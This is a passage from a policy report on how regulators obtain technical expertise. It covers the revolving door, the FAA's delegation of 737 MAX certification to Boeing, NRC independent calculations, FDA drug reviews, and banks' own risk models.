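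Other research on banking favours the more innocent explanation, that tough enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. They found that more people moved in both directions between regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense, which would be odd if banks were rewarding officials for leaving them alone. But the figures are for whole states, so they can't show how any one official treated any one bank.

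Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' measured risk fell after the firms hired people from their regulators. This suggests that the hires brought real expertise. It is much weaker evidence about how those people behaved while they were still regulators.

Less is known about experts who move from industry into government, even though regulators most need them for their tacit knowledge. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on staff who leave SEC enforcement inconclusive and turns to a different risk of capture. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) says Cox and Thomas are concerned about the SEC's division heads and the cultural biases the revolving door may expose the agency to. For example, a former industry lawyer might sincerely think a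 common practice is harmless because everyone he respects does it. The post argues that the revolving door's effects vary by agency, which is a fair reading of the evidence.

None of these studies covers engineers who judge whether a machine is safe. Boeing employees who certify parts on behalf of the American aviation regulator are on Boeing's payroll, which is a closer tie than the hope of a job. But an unsafe aircraft can kill people and ruin its maker, whereas a weak patent carries no such risks for the law firm that filed it, so it would be a mistake to apply the 8.5 points to aviation.

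### Capture without a job offer

The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries typically obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. On this view, a regulator that serves its industry is doing what the industry wanted from the start. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply a stricter test for regulatory capture. They want evidence that regulation has repeatedly moved away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

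By that standard, a regulator can favour an industry without being captured. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, explains how in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, a chapter in the same book. The more complex an industry is, the fewer outsiders understand it, so its regulator has to get information and trained staff from the industry. Legislators can't easily tell whether the resulting rules are good, so they may have to choose between rules that favour the firms and no rules at all.

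A simplified example, not McCarty's own, shows why even an honest regulator might go along with this. Suppose an agency has to set a safety margin and that the harm from a wrong figure grows with the square of the error. Working alone, the agency typically misses the right figure by 4 units, too high or too low. The firm knows the right figure but recommends one that is 3 units too lenient. The expected harm is

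4² = 16 if the agency decides alone, and 3² = 9 if it follows the firm.

So the public does better if the agency accepts advice that it knows to be biased. But if the agency hires better engineers and cuts its typical error to 2, the loss from deciding alone falls to 4, and it should ignore the firm. The engineers would be useful even if the agency kept asking for advice, because the firm could then shade its figure by just under 2 units, rather than just under 4, before the agency would do better alone.

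McCarty's argument is theoretical, and the studies of officials' careers can't really test it because they compare people within one agency. If everyone there learned the subject from the industry, officials who left and those who stayed might share the same bias, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The argument is weaker where a company's rivals have something to gain by speaking up.

### Cooling-off periods

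The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not do certain kinds of work. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes the case of Robert Khuzami, who ran the SEC's enforcement division before joining the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. For one year he could not personally appear before the SEC for the firm's clients, but he could advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Khuzami denied that the revolving door weakened enforcement and cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers.

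A rule like this stops a former official from pressuring old colleagues. It does much less to prevent favours done before leaving, the kind the patent study found. It would discourage those favours only if it made the official less attractive to hire, and a firm that mainly wants advice might not mind waiting a year for the official to appear in court.

A ban on taking the job at all would be stronger, but it would make recruiting harder for the agency. If a patent examiner on $104,000 could start at a law firm on $160,000, making her wait a year would cost her $56,000. Spread over three years at the patent office, that is nearly $19,000 a year, so the office might have to raise her pay by 18% to make the job as attractive as before. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such bans could put off talented applicants, and that hopes of a better job may also make examiners work harder. Their data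 can't show whether those losses would outweigh the benefit of less biased decisions.

A narrower ban that only stopped examiners from joining firms whose applications they had handled would miss part of the problem. Examiners were also lenient towards nearby firms that never hired them, presumably because they didn't yet know which firm would hire them.

An agency can also leave people free to move but make favours harder to do. The patent office already assigns applications to examiners almost at random. Supervisors are supposed to review junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and have their own targets, so they mostly approve the decisions with little scrutiny. The office could have a second examiner redo a random sample, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Two examiners might honestly disagree about one invention, but a habit of favouring one law firm would show over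 hundreds of applications. The office could also remove the firm's name from the papers, but law firms can ask to discuss an application with the examiner by phone or in person, so the examiner would often learn the name anyway.

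## Why does aviation let manufacturers' engineers certify aircraft?

Boeing employees made many of the official findings that allowed its 737 MAX airliner to carry passengers. Boeing paid them, but when they signed a finding they acted for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. American manufacturers had done their own engineering analysis since the 1920s, but originally a federal engineer had to approve it. On the MAX, a Boeing engineer often approved it on the FAA's behalf.

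### How the FAA approves a design

Certifying a large airliner typically takes about five years. FAA's *How it Works* and the agency's other guides describe these main steps:

1. The company and the FAA agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design has to meet. If the rules don't cover some feature, the FAA can add special conditions. The two sides record their negotiations in "issue papers" and must close them all before the FAA grants a certificate.
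2. The company writes a certification plan, which explains how it will show that it meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. FAA's *ePSCP guide*, a manual on writing these plans, lists shorter reviews and more predictable schedules among the benefits of a good one.
3. The company builds prototypes, and inspectors check that they match the drawings. The FAA then authorises the official flight tests and oversees them.
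4. For each rule, somebody examines the evidence and makes a finding that the design complies. This can be an FAA engineer or someone the FAA has authorised.
5. A final board confirms that the findings are complete, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

Under the Changed Product Rule, a company that modifies an old design generally has to meet the latest rules only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. The MAX had to meet a mix of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied to have it certified.

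The type certificate covers only the design. Every aircraft that leaves the factory also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. An inspector at this stage can catch a loose panel but not a design flaw, because an aircraft built exactly to a flawed design will match it.

### Who makes the findings

Federal law lets the FAA delegate testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it can authorise a whole company to do this work. The company then runs a unit of employees who represent the FAA.

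The best figures on Boeing's unit come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA set up after the second crash. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led 28 members from the FAA, the space agency NASA and nine other aviation authorities. They found that the FAA had initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and had handed over more as the work went on. They described the unit's share of approvals and findings as "a high percentage".

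Because Boeing's unit was allowed to accept the plans, it could approve both the method of showing compliance and the result. The reviewers thought it was unusual for a manufacturer to have this power, though they had not fully surveyed other companies.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and some of those may have been new to the job. Each of Boeing's five airliner programmes had two FAA technical staff. If each of the 1,500 had made just one finding a week, and each FAA engineer could have reviewed five, the office could have checked

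24 × 5 = 120 findings a week, or 8% of them,

with no time left for the findings it had kept for itself.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation first point to the volume of work. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on an aviation blog, argues that the FAA cannot reproduce Boeing's technical organisation. It estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. These are loose estimates, but nobody disputes that the gap is huge. Boeing's engineers also know the current design, which an official would have to learn from them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that delegation gives a regulator a pool of expertise, and noted that most aviation authorities use it.

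Defenders of this system can also point to aviation's safety record. When the review reported, the worldwide five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had been killed on a US airline in more than ten years. In 2017, the year the FAA certified the MAX, it and the industry published a guide in which they looked forward to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in companies' compliance work.

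The safety record is only indirect evidence for delegation, because it also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The volume of work justifies some delegation, but not an FAA office of only 24 engineers to oversee Boeing's unit. An office of 150 would still have been tiny next to Boeing, but it would have had one engineer for every ten members of the unit instead of one for every 62.

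More staff would not remove the barrier Downer describes, which leaves regulators judging an aircraft's makers instead of the aircraft itself. If he is right, a regulator should investigate those people as seriously as it would the aircraft. It needs to know whether they have the right skills, whether they can report bad news and what happens to them when they do. The FAA had some of this information about Boeing before the MAX crashed.

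### The software on the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with older models. This software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail.

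Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds. In a covering letter to the FAA, Hart described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

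The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the airflow, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes three flights on which this happened. On 28 October 2018, a third pilot riding in the cockpit of a Lion Air flight to Jakarta recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported other warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS activated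 four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people.

Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a false activation. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would travel

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and had called the result "catastrophic".

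### What the FAA knew about it

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff. But the reviewers found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Many of the MAX's documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing sent the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis only just before the official flight tests, too late for the FAA to influence the design. The full analysis, including its most important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

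The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS with its own engineers. It later delegated that responsibility to Boeing's unit, and so gave up a good chance to find out how the system had changed.

The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They thought fully informed staff would have demanded an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the rules didn't address. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The reviewers had the advantage of hindsight, since they knew from two crashes which system to examine. But the FAA's engineers never had the complete description of MCAS they would have needed to look for the problem.

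### Disclosure, competence and pressure

Some of Boeing's authorised employees knew things that the FAA needed to know. The House committee's Democratic staff documented several cases in the report they wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 one of these employees agreed that Boeing should not emphasise MCAS as a new function, because doing so might increase costs, certification work and pilot training. Four knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which the warning for disagreement between the two angle sensors didn't work.

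The committee's staff conceded that not all of this broke the rules, and that Boeing had no duty to report the simulator result. Stricter enforcement would therefore not have been enough, because the FAA had given Boeing too much discretion over what to report.

The FAA also lacked competence in some areas, including human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, where it had very few experts. Boeing's four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, which allowed pilots one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The FAA had written this for test pilots, who know what fault is coming, and the three seconds dated from the 1960s. The reviewers could find no research that supported it. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to events the pilots expected. An FAA engineer who checked Boeing's assumption against the agency's guidance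 would have passed it.

One of Boeing's probability calculations also needed a knowledgeable critic. Boeing had classed a certain MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. MCAS itself could then fail a thousand times as often:

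1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The reviewers thought that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for this calculation. A clerk could have checked the multiplication, but only a specialist would have known that the figure didn't belong in it.

In Boeing's own 2016 survey of its authorised employees, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Someone can feel pressure without giving in to it, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But the FAA's Boeing office had also interviewed members of the unit and formally found undue pressure.

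Boeing's procedures also made it harder to take problems to the FAA. An authorised employee with a problem had to try to solve it within the unit before involving the FAA's experts, and had to give the unit a summary of any conversation with them. In 2016 one employee raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings, which later played central parts in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not take them to the FAA, whereas McWade, the inspector who objected to R101's gasbags, had written to the Air Ministry.

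The House committee's staff blamed regulatory capture. Their best evidence is several cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft. Delegation by itself is weaker evidence of capture. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43% of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% did not believe the agency would address safety concerns. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether the ODA system was desirable, and said that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays engaged.

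The MAX supports Downer's description of how the FAA works, but it is a poor example of a knowledge gap that regulators cannot close. The FAA's later review of the aircraft (FAA, 2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. Given a clear description of MCAS, an engineer would not have needed years of experience at Boeing to ask what would happen if the sensor failed. Downer's argument applies better to the 1 in 1,000 figure. Even if the FAA had to rely on trust, its own finding of undue pressure gave it a reason to trust Boeing's unit less and review the MCAS documents itself.

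### The 2020 law

In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took up a certification bill. Its *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) presented the bill as an answer to the committee staff's report. That December, Congress passed a reform, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

The Act deals with all three kinds of failure. Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must also approve the people who join a company's authorised unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties.

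The 737 MAX 10, a longer version of the aircraft, was the first airliner certified under the full Act, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA approved it on 20 October 2026 and required an improved system for measuring the angle of the airflow. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports more than 2,000 hours of test flights and about 1,000 hours of ground tests. Boeing had unveiled the aircraft in 2017, but technical problems also caused delays, so the length of the wait doesn't measure the Act's effect. Boeing expects to deliver the first ones in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), so the new process has no safety record yet.

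### Boeing's authority in 2026

In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. This time the cause was poor workmanship in Boeing's factories rather than the aircraft's design. The FAA capped MAX production, and Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing's self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025) reports that the limit was still 38 aircraft a month in September 2025. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

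According to FAA (2026), Boeing lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates before the accident. It lost that power for the MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the larger 787 in 2022, because of production defects. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) instead lists the loss among the accident's consequences. Removing the power suited the 787's production defects but not the MAX's problem, since an aircraft with the original MCAS would have matched its approved design and passed. The FAA's separate review of the redesigned software addressed the cause of the crashes.

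According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return the power in 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections. The panel accident halted the attempt.

The FAA was more systematic the second time. From 29 September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's alternated weeks issuing the certificates for some aircraft (FAA 2025). After eight months, the FAA reported "comparable production quality findings" from the two groups, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

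This resembles the comparison of state and federal bank examiners, and it is much better evidence than three inspections. However, the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own. The method also works better for common defects than for rare ones. Suppose each group examined 150 aircraft, and one aircraft in 500 had a defect as serious as the Alaska Airlines panel. The chance that none of the 300 had it would be

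(1 − 1/500)^300 ≈ 0.55,

so the trial would probably not have shown which group was better at catching it.

Boeing has thus regained the power it lost over finished aircraft. Its authorised unit also still works on designs, under an authorisation that the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025. But Boeing cannot approve a new model by itself, and the FAA still inspects and audits the factories. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing's new 737 production line must complete an FAA audit before it can start deliveries.

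## How do nuclear power, medicines, banking and telecoms obtain expertise?

The FAA and Boeing's own employees share the work of certifying an airliner. Stein and colleagues examined how other regulators divide such work, comparing nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. The researchers split each audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

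Stein and colleagues scored each industry on criticality and market concentration. Criticality combines the harm outsiders could suffer, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a claim and the sensitivity of the information involved. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so four equal firms score 2,500 (4 × 25²) and a hundred equal firms score 100 (100 × 1²). They count anything above 1,000 as high. Nuclear power generation scores 1,500, air transport 1,030 and medical equipment 191.

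Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in industries that were critical and had few firms. They did most in the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, followed by aviation, and least in company accounts, credit ratings and radio devices. This makes practical sense, since an agency can examine a few dozen nuclear plants one by one but not every model of wireless speaker. Medical devices fit the pattern less well, because the government helps to develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it even though hundreds of firms make the devices.

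Stein and colleagues also estimated how many public employees audit each industry in the United States, and what share of them are technical specialists.

| Regime | Public staff who audit | Technical share |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,822 | 86% |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | nearly 100% |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 5% at most |
| Radio devices | 8 | 28% |

These figures are rough. The researchers estimated the figure for radio devices by assuming that a government laboratory divides its staff evenly among its listed duties.

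The comparison describes how governments divide the work, but it doesn't measure whether audits catch more problems when public bodies do more of it. It also ranks the nine regimes instead of placing them on a scale, so the gap between first and second could be large or tiny. Some of the ratings look doubtful. The researchers based their rating of the harm medical software could do on the risk of an accident with dangerous goods in a British government register. The register gives this risk a limited impact and a likelihood of 1% to 5%, which is low on the researchers' own scale, but they rated it high. They also rated information about radio devices as highly sensitive in the appendix but less sensitive in the main text. With only nine cases, changing a few such ratings could reorder the ranking. Concentration may also partly result from regulation, because small firms tend to leave an industry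 when inspection is expensive.

The comparison leaves out enforcement. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that compliance suffered when a regime was weak in any of four areas: leadership and staff, security requirements, verification, or enforcement. The factories in Gujarat that were only slightly over the pollution limit illustrate weak enforcement, since honest audits didn't make them cleaner.

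American regulators in the four sectors employ different mixes of lawyers and monitors, the staff who examine firms. In a count by the law professor Rory Van Loo, reprinted by Stein and colleagues, monitors make up more than 85% of the two groups combined at the agencies for nuclear power, medicines and banks, but only 34% at the telecoms agency.

### Nuclear power

At an American nuclear plant, the operator and its suppliers do most of the engineering and produce most of the evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the safety rules, inspects the plant and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

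The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, where they can watch a pump test or ask about an odd reading without waiting for a report from the company. A job notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, requires an engineering degree or equivalent experience and offers some residents an extra 15% of basic pay to stay in the job. Inspectors who spend years at one plant may grow too friendly with its staff, so the NRC has traditionally limited them to seven years at a site.

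The agency can also check an operator's calculations by doing its own. NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes the computer codes that it has developed for this purpose. For example, an operator that wants to use a new fuel may have to show that the fuel would not overheat if a cooling pipe burst. NRC rules limit the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding in such an accident to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The NRC's staff can test the claim as follows:

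1. A code called SCALE estimates how much heat the fuel gives off after the reactor shuts down.
2. FAST calculates the temperature, pressure and deformation of the fuel rods before the accident.
3. TRACE starts from those conditions and simulates the loss of cooling water, while PARCS supplies the reactor's changing power.
4. The staff compare the highest cladding temperature with the legal limit and with the operator's own figure.

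If the two results differ, the staff know where to start asking questions. They can also change one assumption at a time to see which matter most.

Still, the NRC's calculations are only partly independent of the companies'. Its codes need measurements of how materials behave, and for new fuels the agency is seeking some of these from the manufacturers. If a manufacturer overstated the strength of its cladding, the company's calculation and the NRC's could contain the same error. Sharing codes can also lead both sides to make the same mistake. According to the NRC's list, companies that apply to renew a plant's licence use one of its codes, MACCS, to study severe accidents. In NRC (2019), a draft plan for new types of reactor, the agency's staff aimed to develop a common set of tools and data with outside researchers. Common tools save money and make it easier to trace a disagreement to a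 wrong input, but they don't help a regulator find a wrong equation in the code that both sides use.

All this takes money and skilled people. The NRC had about $1 billion to spend in the 2026 fiscal year, and 93% of it was fee-based, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Since October 2026, fixed caps have limited what the agency can charge for many of its reviews. If a review is harder than expected, the NRC may be unable to bill for the extra work, which gives it a reason to finish quickly.

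Staffing is a more immediate problem. Between October 2025 and June 2026, 357 people left the NRC and it hired 72. The losses slowed in the last three months, when 68 left and 55 joined. The agency expected to use about 2,453 full-time equivalents in the fiscal year, an eighth fewer than its budget allowed. Its 2027 request covers 2,606, which is more than it was using, although the NRC describes it as a 7% cut from the 2026 budget. So the 2026 shortage came from failing to keep or replace people rather than from a lack of funded posts. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that some senators at a hearing in May wondered whether a smaller NRC could keep up its standards. The 2027 request also cuts reactor research, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*, and the codes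 will need new research to cover new kinds of reactor.

The NRC is also collecting less evidence itself. In March 2026 it approved changes that reduce routine inspection hours by an estimated 38% (NRC, 2026). It kept the resident inspectors but will send fewer and smaller teams from its regional offices. Part of the reduction dates from 2025, when inspectors began completing the minimum number of samples for each procedure instead of a higher "nominal" number (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

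The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. That is a reasonable case for moving inspectors to other work, but an inspection that finds nothing may still be useful if the operator keeps the plant in order because it expects an inspector. The NRC also changed how it assesses findings, so it will record fewer minor ones. A fall in the number of findings after 2026 therefore won't be enough to show whether the plants have become safer.

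Operators will also take over one of the NRC's tests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required mock terrorist attacks on every plant every three years. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these exercises by 2028 and will then observe while operators run them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects to the change in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). An observer can see whether the guards stop the attackers, but may find it hard to tell whether the operator planned an easy attack.

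The NRC's worst known lapse of recent decades had little to do with a lack of expertise. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the nozzles on the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the lid's steel to its thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The company had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections.

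### Operators as intelligent customers

British nuclear regulation relies more on the operator's own expertise. Under condition 36 of its licence, an operator must keep enough staff and money to run the site safely, and must control any reorganisation that could affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expects the operator to be an "intelligent customer", which means it must understand all the work it gives to contractors well enough to specify, supervise and check it.

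An operator may hire a contractor to write its safety case, but it must make sure that the contractor is qualified, follows a suitable method and uses the right data and assumptions. The operator doesn't need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself, but it must understand the limits of the analysis well enough to challenge it, and be able to take the lead in presenting the argument to the regulator.

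The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prefers these people to be the operator's own employees, but it accepts "embedded contractors" who train and work under the operator's rules. It doesn't accept the company that designed the reactor, however long that company stays involved. A new operator needs a plan for learning the design from that company, and should know more and rely on it less as construction goes on. The operator also has to plan for specialist contractors leaving.

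Under this arrangement, both the operator and ONR know enough to check the contractor's work, so either may catch a mistake. ONR still has to judge the safety case, because the operator has an interest in opening the plant on time. ONR says decisions about contractors contributed to problems in building the reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and to the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. These cases show why an operator should understand what it buys, but not how well the British rule works, because ONR's guide doesn't compare operators that follow the rule with operators that don't.

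### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States designs the clinical trials and pays for them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plans and can stop a trial before it starts. The company normally has to choose its main measure of success in advance, so it can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. Hospitals and contractors then collect the data for the company.

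The FDA can check a drug company's summary against the trial data. It receives the results for each patient in a standard electronic form, and its statisticians rerun the company's analyses and try others. Its doctors can read individual patients' records, and its inspectors visit some of the trial sites to check the data against the original records. The European Medicines Agency has mostly assessed the companies' own analyses, though in 2022 it began a pilot project using the raw data.

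This access allowed an FDA reviewer to challenge a company's findings about the diabetes drug Avandia. GlaxoSmithKline had run a trial of more than 4,400 patients, called RECORD, and reported that the drug did not increase deaths and hospital admissions from heart disease overall. In 2010 the reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through individual case records and argued that the company had missed or misclassified heart problems in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA restricted sales and required an independent review. Researchers at Duke University reclassified the outcomes and got results close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

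Marciniak needed the trial records, not just a summary, to raise his doubts. The FDA learned that his objections made little difference to the result only because someone else could check the same records. But neither he nor the Duke researchers could find a heart attack that nobody had written down, so even this kind of checking depends on how carefully the company ran the trial.

The problem was different with Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The FDA's statistical reviewer had the trial data and the skill to analyse it, but like the inspector who objected to R101's gasbags, he did not have the final say. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted failure. With more data, a high dose seemed to help in one trial but not in the other. The reviewer was not convinced. Of the agency's eleven outside advisers, ten voted against treating the favourable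 trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was undecided. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, because it removed a protein from the brain that many researchers associate with the disease. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen on the application, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

Critics of the FDA often blame the fees it collects from drug companies. Congress introduced them in 1992, when reviews commonly took two years or more and the agency could not afford enough reviewers. In the 2026 fiscal year a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human drugs.

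A drug company has much less power over the FDA than a Gujarat factory had over its auditor. It pays the same fee whether the FDA approves the drug or rejects it, and it can't take the application to a more agreeable agency. But every five years the industry negotiates with the FDA over the terms attached to the fees, including deadlines for reviews. The fees are therefore more likely to make the FDA hurry than to get a company a particular verdict.

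Some evidence suggests that review deadlines do harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Hard cases may also be more likely to reach the deadline, in which case the drugs would have been riskier anyway.

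Slow reviews also harm patients, who go without drugs that would have helped them. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews funded by fees had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had taken 56,000 at most. These estimates strongly support paying for more reviewers, though the estimate of harm counts only drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The case for letting the industry negotiate the deadlines is weaker, since Congress could pay for the same reviewers out of taxes.

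Fees do not protect the FDA from politics either. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA employees, nearly a fifth of the agency's staff. The department promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but they rely on other staff to arrange inspections, run computer systems and write policy.

### Banks' own risk models

Bank regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Under the usual international minimum, capital must be at least 8% of the bank's assets, adjusted for risk. On €1 billion of ordinary company loans with a risk weight of 100%, the bank needs €80 million of capital. If the weight is 50%, it needs €40 million and can use the other €40 million to support more loans.

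Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, let large banks use their own models to work out many of the risk weights that determine how much capital they must hold. A bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default, and the more advanced banks also estimated how much they would lose. Regulators wrote the formula that converted these estimates into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve each model, but the bank built it and supplied the data. The older rules had treated nearly all company loans as equally risky, and banks knew their borrowers better than officials could. But banks also had a financial incentive to describe their borrowers as safe, because lower risk weights let them hold less capital.

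*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) tested whether German banks' own models understated the risk of their loans. The banks moved loans to these models in stages, so the same bank could have some loans under its own model and others under the standard rule. Loans under the models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often than those under the standard rule. The banks had also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the people who made the loans knew they were riskier than the models implied.

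American evidence supports the same conclusion. Large loans to companies often come from several banks at once, and each bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default. Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks short of capital, which had the most to gain from a low figure, gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same borrower.

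Supervisors can catch some of this if they put enough people on it. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of models at 65 banks. They raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total covered by those models. At 8%, that meant

€275 billion × 0.08 = €22 billion

of extra capital. The banks had been using many of these models for years by then.

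### Stress tests on supervisors' models

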